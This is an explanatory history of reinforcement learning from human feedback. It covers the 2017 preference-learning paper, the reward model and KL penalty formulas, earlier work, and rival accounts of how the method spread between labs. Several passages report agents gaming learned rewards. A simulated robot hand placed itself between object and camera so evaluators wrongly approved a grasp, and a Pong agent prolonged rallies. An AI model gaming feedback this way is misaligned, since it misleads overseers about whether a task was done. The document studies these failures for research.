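# How reinforcement learning from human feedback spread from OpenAI and DeepMind to every frontier lab

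## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works, as first shown in 2017

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a machine learning model to produce outputs that people prefer. People pick the better of two outputs, and a separate network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict what people will approve of. The model in training then learns by trial and error to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The best-known use of RLHF is in chatbots. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described it as the central method for fine-tuning the most capable language models, and named OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat as examples.

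*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reported joint work by OpenAI, a research company in San Francisco, and DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google owns. They tested the technique on simulated robots and old Atari video games. Explaining how it reached competing companies within about six years requires looking at both people and documents. It also requires knowing how the method works, which parts were new in 2017, and which had already been published.

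### Learning a goal that nobody can write down

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each step. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to raise the total reward. Someone has to supply the reward, and in a video game the score will do. Christiano and colleagues point out that for a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, it is unclear how to compute a suitable reward from the robot's sensors, and a simple stand-in often produces behaviour that earns the reward but isn't what anyone wanted.

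Demonstrations are one way round this, but people cannot easily demonstrate how to move a nonhuman body with many joints. They can usually still recognise good movement, but grading every step would take them far too much time, because these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The 2017 method therefore uses a small number of human judgements to train a reward model, which does the grading.

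Three processes run at the same time. In one, the policy plays the game or moves the robot, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the reward that the reward model predicts. The algorithm does not use the environment's own reward. In the Atari games, the researchers covered the on-screen score with a black patch, because a network that takes the screen image as input could have used the score.

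As the agent trains, the system shows a person pairs of video clips of the agent's recent behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls it a tie, or says the two cannot be compared. Contractors did most of this work. They received a one- or two-sentence description of each task, did not need to understand the algorithm, and took three to five seconds to judge an average pair. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

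The remaining process runs asynchronously with the others and refits the reward model to the comparisons received so far. The updated reward model is immediately used to train the policy, whose changed behaviour supplies new clips.

To choose which pairs of clips to show people, the researchers trained several reward models, each on a different random sample of the existing comparisons, and selected the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. They called this a crude approximation and found that on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

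The method works with any reinforcement learning algorithm that suits the domain and can handle a reward that shifts as the reward model changes. The researchers used advantage actor-critic (A2C) for the Atari games and trust region policy optimization for the robots, and left nearly all the usual settings unchanged.

### Turning choices into scores

A comparison says which clip is better and gives no number. To get numbers, the authors used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of 1952 that explains the outcomes of paired comparisons by giving each item a hidden score. Chess ratings rest on much the same idea. A clip's score is the sum of the rewards that the reward model $\hat r$ predicts for its steps, and the predicted probability that a person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ is

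$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

where $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and the action at step $t$. Suppose that two clips score 1.2 and 0.2. Then $e^{1.2}$ is 3.32 and $e^{0.2}$ is 1.22, and 3.32 divided by their sum is 0.73: the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer the first clip. Only the gap between the scores counts. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would predict the same 73%, which is why the authors rescaled the rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before training the policy on them.

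Training the reward model means making such predictions agree with what people chose. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss. If $p$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip of a pair, and $1-p$ the probability for the second, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{\text{all pairs}} \big( -\mu(1) \ln p - \mu(2) \ln (1-p) \big)$$

The label $\mu$ records the person's answer. It puts all its weight on the preferred clip, or half on each for a tie. With the scores of the example, the possible answers have these consequences:

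| The person's answer | $\mu(1)$, $\mu(2)$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The first clip is better | 1, 0 | −ln 0.731 = 0.31 |
| The second clip is better | 0, 1 | −ln 0.269 = 1.31 |
| The clips are equally good | ½, ½ | (0.31 + 1.31) / 2 = 0.81 |
| Impossible to compare | no label | none: the pair is left out |

The training step adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the loss. A comparison changes the gap between the two scores more strongly when the difference between the prediction and the label is larger. If the person picks the first clip, that difference is 0.27, and the gap widens a little. If the person picks the second, it is 0.73, and the gap shrinks nearly three times as strongly. A tie also narrows the gap, with a difference of 0.23.

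People sometimes press the wrong button, even when the answer is obvious. The plain formula doesn't account for this: its predicted chance that a person picks the lower-scoring option falls towards zero as the gap in scores grows, so one slip can produce an enormous loss. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" therefore assumes that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This caps every prediction at 95% and the loss on any single comparison at about 3.0.

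Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score them because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons. On the robotics tasks, reward models also learned much better from comparisons than from the true total reward for each clip, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much. On Atari, neither was reliably better. Using single frames instead of clips gave much poorer results for the same number of comparisons.

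### What 700 comparisons could teach

The robotics tests covered eight tasks in a physics simulator, including making a legged figure run and balancing a pendulum. The agent could not see each task's true reward, which was used only to measure performance. With 700 comparisons from a person, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks. Other tests replaced the person with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of the program's labels, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to success.

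Labels from real people ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, except on a task with a four-legged figure called Ant. There people did clearly better, apparently because they were told to prefer an upright posture. The evidence from human labels is weaker, though, because each result comes from a single run, while the other curves average five, and one of the authors supplied the feedback for two of the tasks.

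Atari games were harder, and 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven games produced uneven results. On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained with 3,300 labels from the program matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning. On Seaquest and Qbert, agents learned more slowly but got near that level. On Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a good deal but never matched ordinary reinforcement learning. With real human labels, the Qbert agent did not learn to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) were blunter than the paper in DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, writing that the system failed to work at all on Qbert and Breakout.

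In Enduro, a driving game, an agent that learned from human feedback beat the same kind of agent trained on the game's score. An agent that explores at random seldom overtakes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from, whereas people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

The method was mainly intended for tasks with no existing reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that this took less than an hour of human time and about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for a backflip by hand, but the resulting backflip was less elegant. Other agents learned to run on one leg (800 comparisons) and to keep level with other cars in Enduro instead of passing them (about 1,300). The researchers gave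 the feedback for all three tasks themselves, so these results are weaker evidence that untrained people can teach a new skill than the results from contractors.

Christiano and colleagues report in the printed paper that people had to see less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, but in the abstract on the conference's website they give about 0.1%, which matches DeepMind's announcement. For the backflip, people saw 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips, a total of 45 minutes, or about 1% of the agent's 70 hours of behaviour, so the larger figure seems safer to repeat.

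A footnote in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", dropped from the conference version, compares the costs of computing and human labels. An Atari run took about a day on a rented machine with 16 processors and one graphics card, and cost about $25. Five thousand labels took roughly five hours, which cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Labels were now about as cheap as computing, and the paper concludes that further savings in human time would soon bring little benefit. The $36 estimate depends on judgements that take a few seconds each and need no expertise.

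### Where the reward model goes wrong

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have already judged. One test in the 2017 paper showed this by collecting human comparisons only at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies. Leike and colleagues explain that as the agent explores, it reaches situations on which nobody has given feedback, so the reward model may overestimate their value. The agent then learns to seek those situations out. The remedy in 2017 was to keep collecting human comparisons throughout training.

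Fresh comparisons do not help if people misjudge what they see. OpenAI describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it, and the evaluators approved. The researchers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

When OpenAI's researchers applied the method to language models, they added a safeguard that the 2017 system did not have. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, took over from earlier work on music and dialogue a penalty for drifting away from the model with which training began. If $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a reply, $r$ the reward model, $\pi$ the policy and $\rho$ the starting model, the policy trains on the modified reward

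$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

The logarithm measures how much more probable the reply has become since training started. Its average over the policy's own replies is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the deduction is called the KL penalty. The weight $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength.

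For example, a plain reply to a prompt might score 1.2 with the reward model and have a log-ratio of 3, which means the policy is now about 20 times as likely to produce it as the starting model was. A more unusual reply to the same prompt might score 1.5 but have a log-ratio of 8, an increase of about 3,000 times. With a weight of 0.1, the deduction lowers the plain reply's score to 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9 and the unusual reply's to 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, so the plain reply ranks higher despite its lower score from the reward model. With any weight below 0.06, the unusual reply would rank higher.

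The penalty lets the model drift from its starting point but reduces the reward as it does. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that the weight determines how much reward it takes to justify a given departure from the starting model. The policy that maximises the modified reward gives each reply a probability proportional to $\rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. At a weight of 0.1, a lead of 0.3 in the reward model's score therefore justifies a lead of 3 in the log-ratio. The unusual reply's log-ratio leads by 5, so training will make that reply less likely relative to the plain one.

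According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy varied and within the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their experiments on writing style, it also helped define the task, because people judged only the style and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. When the researchers allowed more drift, the reward went up and the samples read less naturally. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the same basic reason, that a policy maximising only the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors.

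How strong the penalty should be depends on how good the reward model is. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that as the penalty's weight shrank, overall performance fell sharply with a 13-billion-parameter reward model but held up better with a 70-billion-parameter one. One test score rose even at the lowest weight, but GPT-4 judged that test and the reward models had been trained on GPT-4's preferences, so the policy was graded on the same preferences it had been trained to satisfy. Too strong a penalty discourages the policy from trying outputs that were unlikely under the starting model. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) proposes relaxing the penalty wherever the starting model was uncertain, which worked better than the standard form in experiments on adding long numbers.

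### What was already known

The loop of acting, comparing and refitting was at least five years old by 2017. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) was motivated by swarms of robots, where the goal is set for the group and nobody can say what reward an individual robot should get. A robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks the demonstration against the best one so far, and the algorithm updates its estimate of the expert's preferences and picks a new policy to try. The estimate is a weighted sum of the shares of time the robot spends in different states. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy in two small test problems, getting a car up a hill and managing a simulated course of cancer treatment.

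Christiano and colleagues say that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as Akrour's. The main practical difference is that people compare short clips, while Akrour's experts ranked whole demonstrations. Christiano and colleagues estimate that using whole demonstrations would take about ten times as much human time per comparison.

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had already used comparisons of short clips in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012). Each question asked for a choice between two brief runs from the same starting point, such as a few seconds of riding a bicycle. One of their ways of choosing the next question was to sample two policies that fitted the answers so far and ask about a situation where the two behaved differently, similar to the use of disagreement between reward models in the 2017 paper. A program stood in for the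 human expert and answered by comparing each run with a target policy that the researchers had designed by hand. In the 2017 paper, real people answered the questions, and the clips didn't have to share a starting point.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" contrasts its method with TAMER, a system by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone in which a person watches an agent live and rates what it does. TAMER also learned a reward from human feedback, but it used ratings instead of comparisons and was applied to tasks that an agent can learn orders of magnitude faster.

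"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" claimed scale as its new contribution. It made human feedback work with deep reinforcement learning, in which large neural networks learn from raw inputs such as screen images, and used it to teach much more complex behaviour than earlier work had. It presented its results as the first evidence that such techniques could scale up economically to state-of-the-art systems. Earlier papers support this claim, since they had already trained systems on human comparisons, but only to produce simpler behaviour. Laboratories therefore needed the 2017 paper, or the people who wrote it, to learn that the method was affordable and which details made it work, not that it was possible. Casper and colleagues credit the paper with popularising today's standard method and with drawing the attention of deep reinforcement learning researchers to human feedback.

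### The six authors

The version in the conference proceedings lists Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind. It also lists Tom Brown at Google Brain, then a separate research group within Google, with a note that he did the work while at OpenAI. DeepMind's announcement counts him among OpenAI's researchers, which makes three from each lab. The 2019 paper on language models lists him at OpenAI again, along with Christiano and Amodei.

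### A narrow and a broad sense of the term

RLHF can mean a specific procedure or a family of procedures. Casper and colleagues use the term narrowly, for methods that combine feedback collection, a reward model, and optimisation of a policy against that reward model. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, define it as a set of techniques for optimising models on human feedback without designing a complex reward function. Taken literally, this definition covers almost any training on human judgements. But they also describe a reward model and a reinforcement learning step when they discuss language models, so both senses can appear in a single paper.

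Several methods fall between the two. Ziegler and colleagues mention a dialogue system whose developers asked people what it should have said and then trained it on the answers. This is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good examples. It uses human feedback but no reward model. Direct preference optimization, a later technique, comes closer. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes how it keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the reward model's score with the policy's own log-ratio, multiplied by $\beta$. Developers can then train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reinforcement learning step.

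Whether RLHF is defined broadly or narrowly can change the date at which a company adopted it, and even whether it did so at all. The narrow definition is more useful for tracing who learned from whom. It requires a reward model fitted to human comparisons, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a system to score well on that model, and a penalty for drifting too far from the original system. That combination is specific enough to look for in a lab's papers, whereas anybody might think of asking people to judge a system's answers.

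## Three accounts of how the method spread, and how to test them

There are three main explanations of how RLHF reached so many companies. Researchers who knew the method may have taken it with them when they changed jobs. Labs may have learned it from published papers, code and data. The third explanation is that labs would have adopted it anyway, because anyone building a product on a language model would eventually have tried it.

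People and publications are rival explanations of how RLHF reached a lab. The claim that labs would have adopted RLHF anyway is about whether the route mattered, so it is compatible with either explanation. It could be true both that a lab got RLHF from a new employee and that it would have got it from a paper a year later if that employee had gone elsewhere.

Much of the dispute comes from an exchange in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his earlier work at OpenAI. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, objected in the comments. They disagreed about whether safety researchers had accelerated dangerous AI development. If other labs would soon have used RLHF anyway, Christiano's work cannot have accelerated that development much, so neither was a neutral observer of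 how the method spread.

### Researchers took it with them

Habryka pointed out that after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, Anthropic was the only other lab focused on making AI more capable that set up its own RLHF pipeline before ChatGPT came out. He did not count Anthropic as a separate case because it was "in substantial parts the same employees" as OpenAI. He put the interval between the two releases at a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half years, which gave other labs even longer to start.

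His claim is still too strong, since DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022. But Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's team for fine-tuning language models, had moved to DeepMind before then. Habryka could therefore discount Sparrow for much the same reason he could discount Anthropic.

The method might have spread as researchers moved between labs, because papers and code leave out some of what researchers know. The code that Ziegler and colleagues released in 2019 worked only with a 124-million-parameter model, while their main experiments used one with 774 million. It also covered only the simpler kind of training, in which people compare texts from the original model and the reward model then stays fixed. For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons over the simpler version 71% of the time. An outsider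 would have had to build that better version from the paper's description.

Managing the people who make the comparisons also takes experience. When picking the best of four texts, where random guessing would give 25% agreement, the OpenAI researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with the contractors on only 38% of choices about positive sentiment and 46% of choices about summaries. A new employee who has managed this kind of work before can save a lab a lot of trial and error.

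Researchers also know which attempts failed. In mid-2017 Alec Radford helped Christiano build a prototype of RLHF with an older type of language model, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Someone inside OpenAI could learn from that attempt years before Christiano described it in his post.

### Labs learned it from publications

By 2019 an outsider could read most of the recipe. Ziegler and colleagues published the formulas for the reward model and the KL penalty, the learning rates, the batch sizes and the number of training episodes. They included the contractors' instructions in an appendix and released the code and some of the human labels. The publisher Manning notes in its edition of Nathan Lambert's RLHF textbook that much of the method's documentation is in academic papers rather than textbooks.

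Other researchers did use these details. Ziegler and colleagues sometimes adjusted the weight $\beta$ of the KL penalty during training, to keep the policy at a chosen distance from the starting model:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}(\pi_t, \rho) - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t (1 + K_\beta e_t)$$

The weight rises if the policy has drifted too far and falls if it has stayed too close. Ziegler and colleagues set $K_\beta$ to 0.1, so one update changes the weight by at most 2%. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) uses the same formula with the same limits of ±0.2, credits them for it, and sets $K_\beta$ to 0.2. Reading the 2019 paper is enough to explain the match.

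Readers can also go wrong by copying a published method too literally. The formula for the reward model's loss in the 2019 paper lacks a minus sign, so minimising it as written would train the model to give low scores to the texts people chose. A specialist would quickly notice the error.

Casper and colleagues credit the 2017 paper with drawing researchers' attention to human feedback. This supports the account, but it is a judgement in a survey, not a measurement. It is also about attention, and a paper can convince a lab that a method is worth trying without teaching it enough to make the method work.

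### Labs would have adopted it anyway

Christiano replied to Habryka that RLHF was "definitely going to be done sooner or later". He argued that his team had worked on it before it had much commercial importance, and that others would have done so once it mattered. He also thought it unrealistic to hope that RLHF would go unused just because nobody had thought of it.

Christiano expected that John Schulman would have used RLHF or something equally good without any earlier work on it. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, and Christiano believed that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. Habryka did not accept the example, because Schulman too was partly motivated by safety, and said that RLHF teams in organisations outside Christiano's influence would be better evidence.

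Ziegler and colleagues mention that Böhm and others were also training summarisation models in 2019, using reinforcement learning and a reward learned from human evaluations. When several groups reach the same idea at the same time, the idea usually does not depend on any one of them. Böhm's work may therefore show that the move to language did not depend on OpenAI. Because both projects came two years after the 2017 paper, however, it cannot show that the move would have happened without that paper.

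The method's older roots are better evidence on that point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to a convergence of economics, philosophy and optimal control, and the comparison experiments of 2012 came five years before the 2017 paper.

"Sooner or later" is hard to disprove without a date. Christiano thought doing the work early was valuable because it let researchers start on harder problems. The claim would be more useful with an estimate of how long the delay would have been. Christiano also allowed that labs might never have adopted RLHF if cruder alternatives had worked just as well, so a lab that used a substitute would not be evidence against his claim.

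### What each account predicts

The accounts make different predictions about labs that hired a mover, meaning someone who had worked on RLHF elsewhere, and about labs that did not.

| Account | Lab that hired a mover | Lab that hired none |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers took it with them | Adopts RLHF after the hire; the mover does important parts of the work; unpublished details match the mover's old lab | Does not adopt it, or does so late and less well |
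| Labs learned it from publications | Adopts it after the main papers and code appear; the hire makes little difference to the date | Adopts it at about the same time, with choices that match published ones |
| Labs would have adopted it anyway | Adopts it once its models and products need it; the hire brings the date forward slightly at most | Adopts it at about the same time, perhaps with different details or a substitute |

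We learn little from a lab that hired a mover and then adopted RLHF, because all three accounts allow for it. The lab may even have hired the mover because it had already decided to use RLHF and needed people who knew how. Labs that adopted it without a mover are more informative, because if they did so quickly and well, movers cannot have been necessary.

Such labs are hard to find today. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported that Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, the standard design for language models, was leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Two days after that announcement, John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. With this much movement, most labs have probably employed people who have used their rivals' methods. The early years offer better comparisons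 because few people had worked on RLHF then, and it is easier to trace where they went.

Separating the effect of publications from what would have happened anyway is even harder. Every lab could read the 2017 paper, so there is no comparison group without access to it. From November 2022, every lab could also see ChatGPT succeed. A company that adopted RLHF after that may not have needed a researcher from another lab or a close reading of the papers to decide that the method was worth trying, but this does not show that it would have adopted RLHF without OpenAI.

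### How the evidence can mislead

The order of events can rule out an explanation, because a lab cannot have learned RLHF from someone who had not yet arrived or from a paper that nobody had written. But outsiders usually know only when a lab published its work, not when it began. OpenAI first published work on RLHF for language models in 2019, two years after Christiano and Radford built their prototype. So a lab that seems to have started after hiring a researcher from another lab could have started before the hire.

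If the same person appears on RLHF papers from two labs, that person may well have brought the method from one to the other. This test doesn't work well for OpenAI and DeepMind, because their researchers wrote the 2017 paper together. OpenAI announced at the time that the two organisations planned to keep collaborating, so a shared author does not show which lab taught the other. Author lists also leave out people who only gave advice, and reports on large models may name hundreds of people, most of whom worked on something else.

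Contribution lists help with this when they state who collected the comparisons, trained the reward model or ran the reinforcement learning, but each lab decides how much detail to include. The first page of the 2019 paper notes only that Daniel Ziegler and Nisan Stiennon contributed equally. Even a full list may leave out a colleague whose advice saved months of work.

Technical choices can reveal a connection between labs that author lists miss. Arbitrary choices, such as an unusual formula, a particular constant or a repeated mistake, are better evidence than choices any competent engineer would make, because two groups are unlikely to arrive at them separately. Even an exact match does not show how a detail spread if it was published, as the formula for adjusting the KL penalty was. A match in an unpublished detail suggests that someone brought it from one lab to the other. A mismatch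 proves little, since someone who changed labs may have found a better method by then.

Citations show which papers the authors thought relevant, which aren't always the sources they learned from. Authors may add a reference after finishing the work, and a researcher who has changed labs may cite their own paper from the previous one. Companies that keep their training methods secret may cite nothing.

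First-hand testimony can explain how someone learned of an idea, which none of the other evidence does directly. But people forget, and they have reasons to claim or decline credit. Christiano described events from up to eight years earlier in a post defending his own decisions, and Habryka was writing from outside the labs.

The main difficulty for all these tests is that people and papers often reach a lab together. The researchers who changed labs wrote many of the important papers, labs hire researchers whose papers they admire, and a new employee may tell colleagues what to read.

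### Where OpenAI got its KL penalty

The KL penalty makes a good small test because Ziegler and colleagues name their source. They say they followed two papers whose lead author was Natasha Jaques, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, first trained a network to predict the next note in a melody. They kept a fixed copy of this network and used reinforcement learning to make another copy follow rules of music theory, with a penalty for moving away from the original. They also used the method to generate molecules with drug-like properties. The objective was to maximise

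$$\mathbb{E}_q[r]/c - D_{KL}[q \,\|\, p]$$

where $p$ is the fixed network, $q$ the network in training, $r$ the reward for following the rules and $c$ a constant. Multiplying everything by $c$ gives the average reward minus $c$ times the KL divergence. This is the average of the modified reward that OpenAI used, with $c$ in place of $\beta$.

The second paper, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019), came closer to RLHF. It applied the same kind of penalty to chatbots. Jaques and her colleagues collected conversations between people and more than 40 chatbots, and computed rewards from signs such as positive sentiment and conversation length. They argued that asking people to press a button to show what they liked would not scale. OpenAI took over the penalty but not the rest of the system. It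 asked people for explicit choices and used PPO, whereas Jaques and her colleagues used a form of Q-learning, a different kind of reinforcement learning.

Judging by the dates, the earlier paper, which came out as a preprint in November 2016, is the more likely source. The chatbot paper appeared in July 2019, only two months before OpenAI's, and Irving's team at OpenAI had been at work since 2018.

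Neither paper lists anyone at OpenAI. *Sequence Tutor* gives Google Brain as an affiliation for four of its six authors and lists the other two at Cambridge. The chatbot paper prints only MIT's address for all eight of its authors, including Shixiang Gu, whom the earlier paper lists at Google Brain, Cambridge and a Max Planck institute. This suggests that printed affiliations are incomplete. Gu later joined the ChatGPT team at OpenAI, but ChatGPT did not exist until 2022. Anyone who searched for shared staff without checking the dates could mistake him for the person who brought the penalty to OpenAI.

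Jaques did not move to OpenAI either. Her profile at the MIT Media Lab lists internships at DeepMind and Google Brain, and according to Degrees Magazine's *The Sky's the Limit*, Google Brain hired her as a research scientist in 2019. If using the penalty had depended on employing its inventors, Google would have had the advantage. But OpenAI, not Google, combined the penalty with a reward model trained on people's explicit choices between texts.

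Jaques did have a personal connection to OpenAI. In the summer of 2018 she was a mentor in OpenAI Scholars, a three-month programme that taught machine learning to eight software developers. In *deephypebot*, Rhodes (2018) describes a language model she built during the programme to write about music, and thanks Jaques for explaining concepts at a whiteboard and introducing her to other experts. OpenAI (2018) lists Irving and Radford, who both co-wrote the 2019 paper, as mentors of other participants. They could easily have heard about the penalty from Jaques, although there is no evidence that they discussed it.

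OpenAI's researchers also had parts of the method already. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), OpenAI's paper on PPO, includes a version with a KL penalty whose weight doubles when the policy changes much more than intended and halves when it changes much less. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017), which Schulman co-wrote, also uses a KL penalty. The important difference is which policy each penalty measures the change from.

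| Work | Starting point for measuring drift | Weight of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Sequence Tutor* | A fixed copy of the pre-trained model | Constant |
| *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* | The policy just before the latest update | Doubles or halves to reach a target |
| Ziegler and colleagues | The fixed model with which training began | Constant, or changes by up to 2% at a time to reach a target |

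A penalty on each update keeps individual steps small, but many small steps can still take the policy a long way. A penalty measured from a fixed starting point applies to the total distance. OpenAI's version uses a fixed starting point, as *Sequence Tutor* does, but its adjustable weight looks more like the one in the PPO paper, so it probably combines an idea from outside the company with one from inside.

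Jaques also drew on earlier work for the KL penalty. *Sequence Tutor* credits KL control, a branch of control theory with work going back to 2007, and claims to be the first to use its methods to improve a pre-trained network. There is no sign that OpenAI's researchers got the same penalty directly from that older work, though they might have.

Later accounts are not always accurate. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, from Lambert's course, describes the 2017 conference version of *Sequence Tutor* as work on dialogue agents, but it was about melodies and molecules. The first-hand accounts are more consistent with each other. Jaques writes on her website that OpenAI later built on techniques from her doctorate. She has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI's researchers named her papers at the time, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to give away credit. Together with the matching formula and the absence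 of anyone who brought the penalty to OpenAI by changing jobs, this makes publication the best-supported route for the penalty, even if a conversation in 2018 first drew OpenAI's attention to it.

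## How OpenAI took the method from simulated robots to ChatGPT

OpenAI took about five years to get from a simulated backflipping robot to ChatGPT, and the work passed to new people several times. Christiano describes these handovers in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, and the author lists and acknowledgements of three OpenAI papers confirm much of his account.

When Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered a version of the method in which a program would supply all the judgements, to show that an agent could learn from a practical amount of feedback. Dario Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that using human judgements from the start would be more compelling. Christiano then hoped to have RLHF working on language models in the first half of 2018. He and Radford built a prototype using an LSTM, a type of neural network that transformers soon replaced in language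 modelling, but it was unpromising. Christiano later estimated that his schedule had been too optimistic by a factor of about two and a half.

Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017. He wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges the arguments. Christiano writes that Irving also thought language models were the most important place to study the problem, and was more convinced of this than Christiano was. In 2018 Irving started a larger team, which had to build its own infrastructure for training language models because colleagues were still developing GPT-2. The team finished its first RLHF project in 2019.

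### A model that learned to copy

Ziegler and colleagues started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. In the style tasks, the model continued a book excerpt for 24 tokens (words or parts of words), and contractors picked the most cheerful or most vividly descriptive of four continuations, depending on the task. In the other tasks, the model summarised Reddit posts or news articles, and contractors picked the best of four summaries.

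Choosing among four texts is a simple extension of the Bradley-Terry formula. The predicted probability that a person picks text $b$ is

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x, y_i)}}$$

If one text scores 1.2 and the other three score 0.2, the probability for the first is 3.32 / (3.32 + 3 × 1.22), or 48%. It would be 25% if all four had the same score. The researchers offered four options so that a contractor could judge them all after reading the prompt only once.

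For style, 5,000 of these choices were enough, and training on 20,000 brought no improvement. Contractors preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness. The researchers also trained a model on scores from a program that could tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Contractors preferred the model trained on human choices to this one 77% of the time, so it had learned something from those choices that the program's scores didn't capture.

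Training the model to summarize took 60,000 human choices. Contractors preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But contractors also preferred a copy of each text's first three sentences to the model's summary, by 55% to 45% for Reddit and 60% to 40% for news.

The model had itself learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. It copied selectively. It opened with the first three words of the post in 28% of cases, but almost never when the post began with a greeting such as "hi" or "hey". The original model skipped greetings too, so the reward model may not be the reason.

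Copying kept the summaries accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained by supervised fine-tuning on human-written summaries. The instructions told contractors to penalise invented information but not copying. A contractor can also quickly check whether a sentence comes from the article. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the contractors had not been judging the kind of quality the researchers wanted the model to learn.

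The low agreement between authors and contractors supports the same conclusion, although the paper reports it inconsistently. The main text puts it at 38% and 46%, but a table in the appendix gives those figures as the agreement among contractors, and lists the agreement between authors and contractors as 44% for sentiment and 38% for Reddit summaries. With either set of figures, contractors agreed with the authors much less often than the authors agreed with each other.

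The researchers blamed much of the difficulty on collecting judgements while the policy was training. The system retrained the reward model 19 times in these runs as new judgements came in. A bug in any component could stop the whole run, and Scale AI, which supplied the contractors, sometimes identified a poor worker only after that person's answers had gone into training. The benefit is also uncertain. The 71% preference for Reddit summaries from the model trained with fresh judgements comes from the paper's introduction, but the results table gives 64%. Results also varied considerably between training runs.

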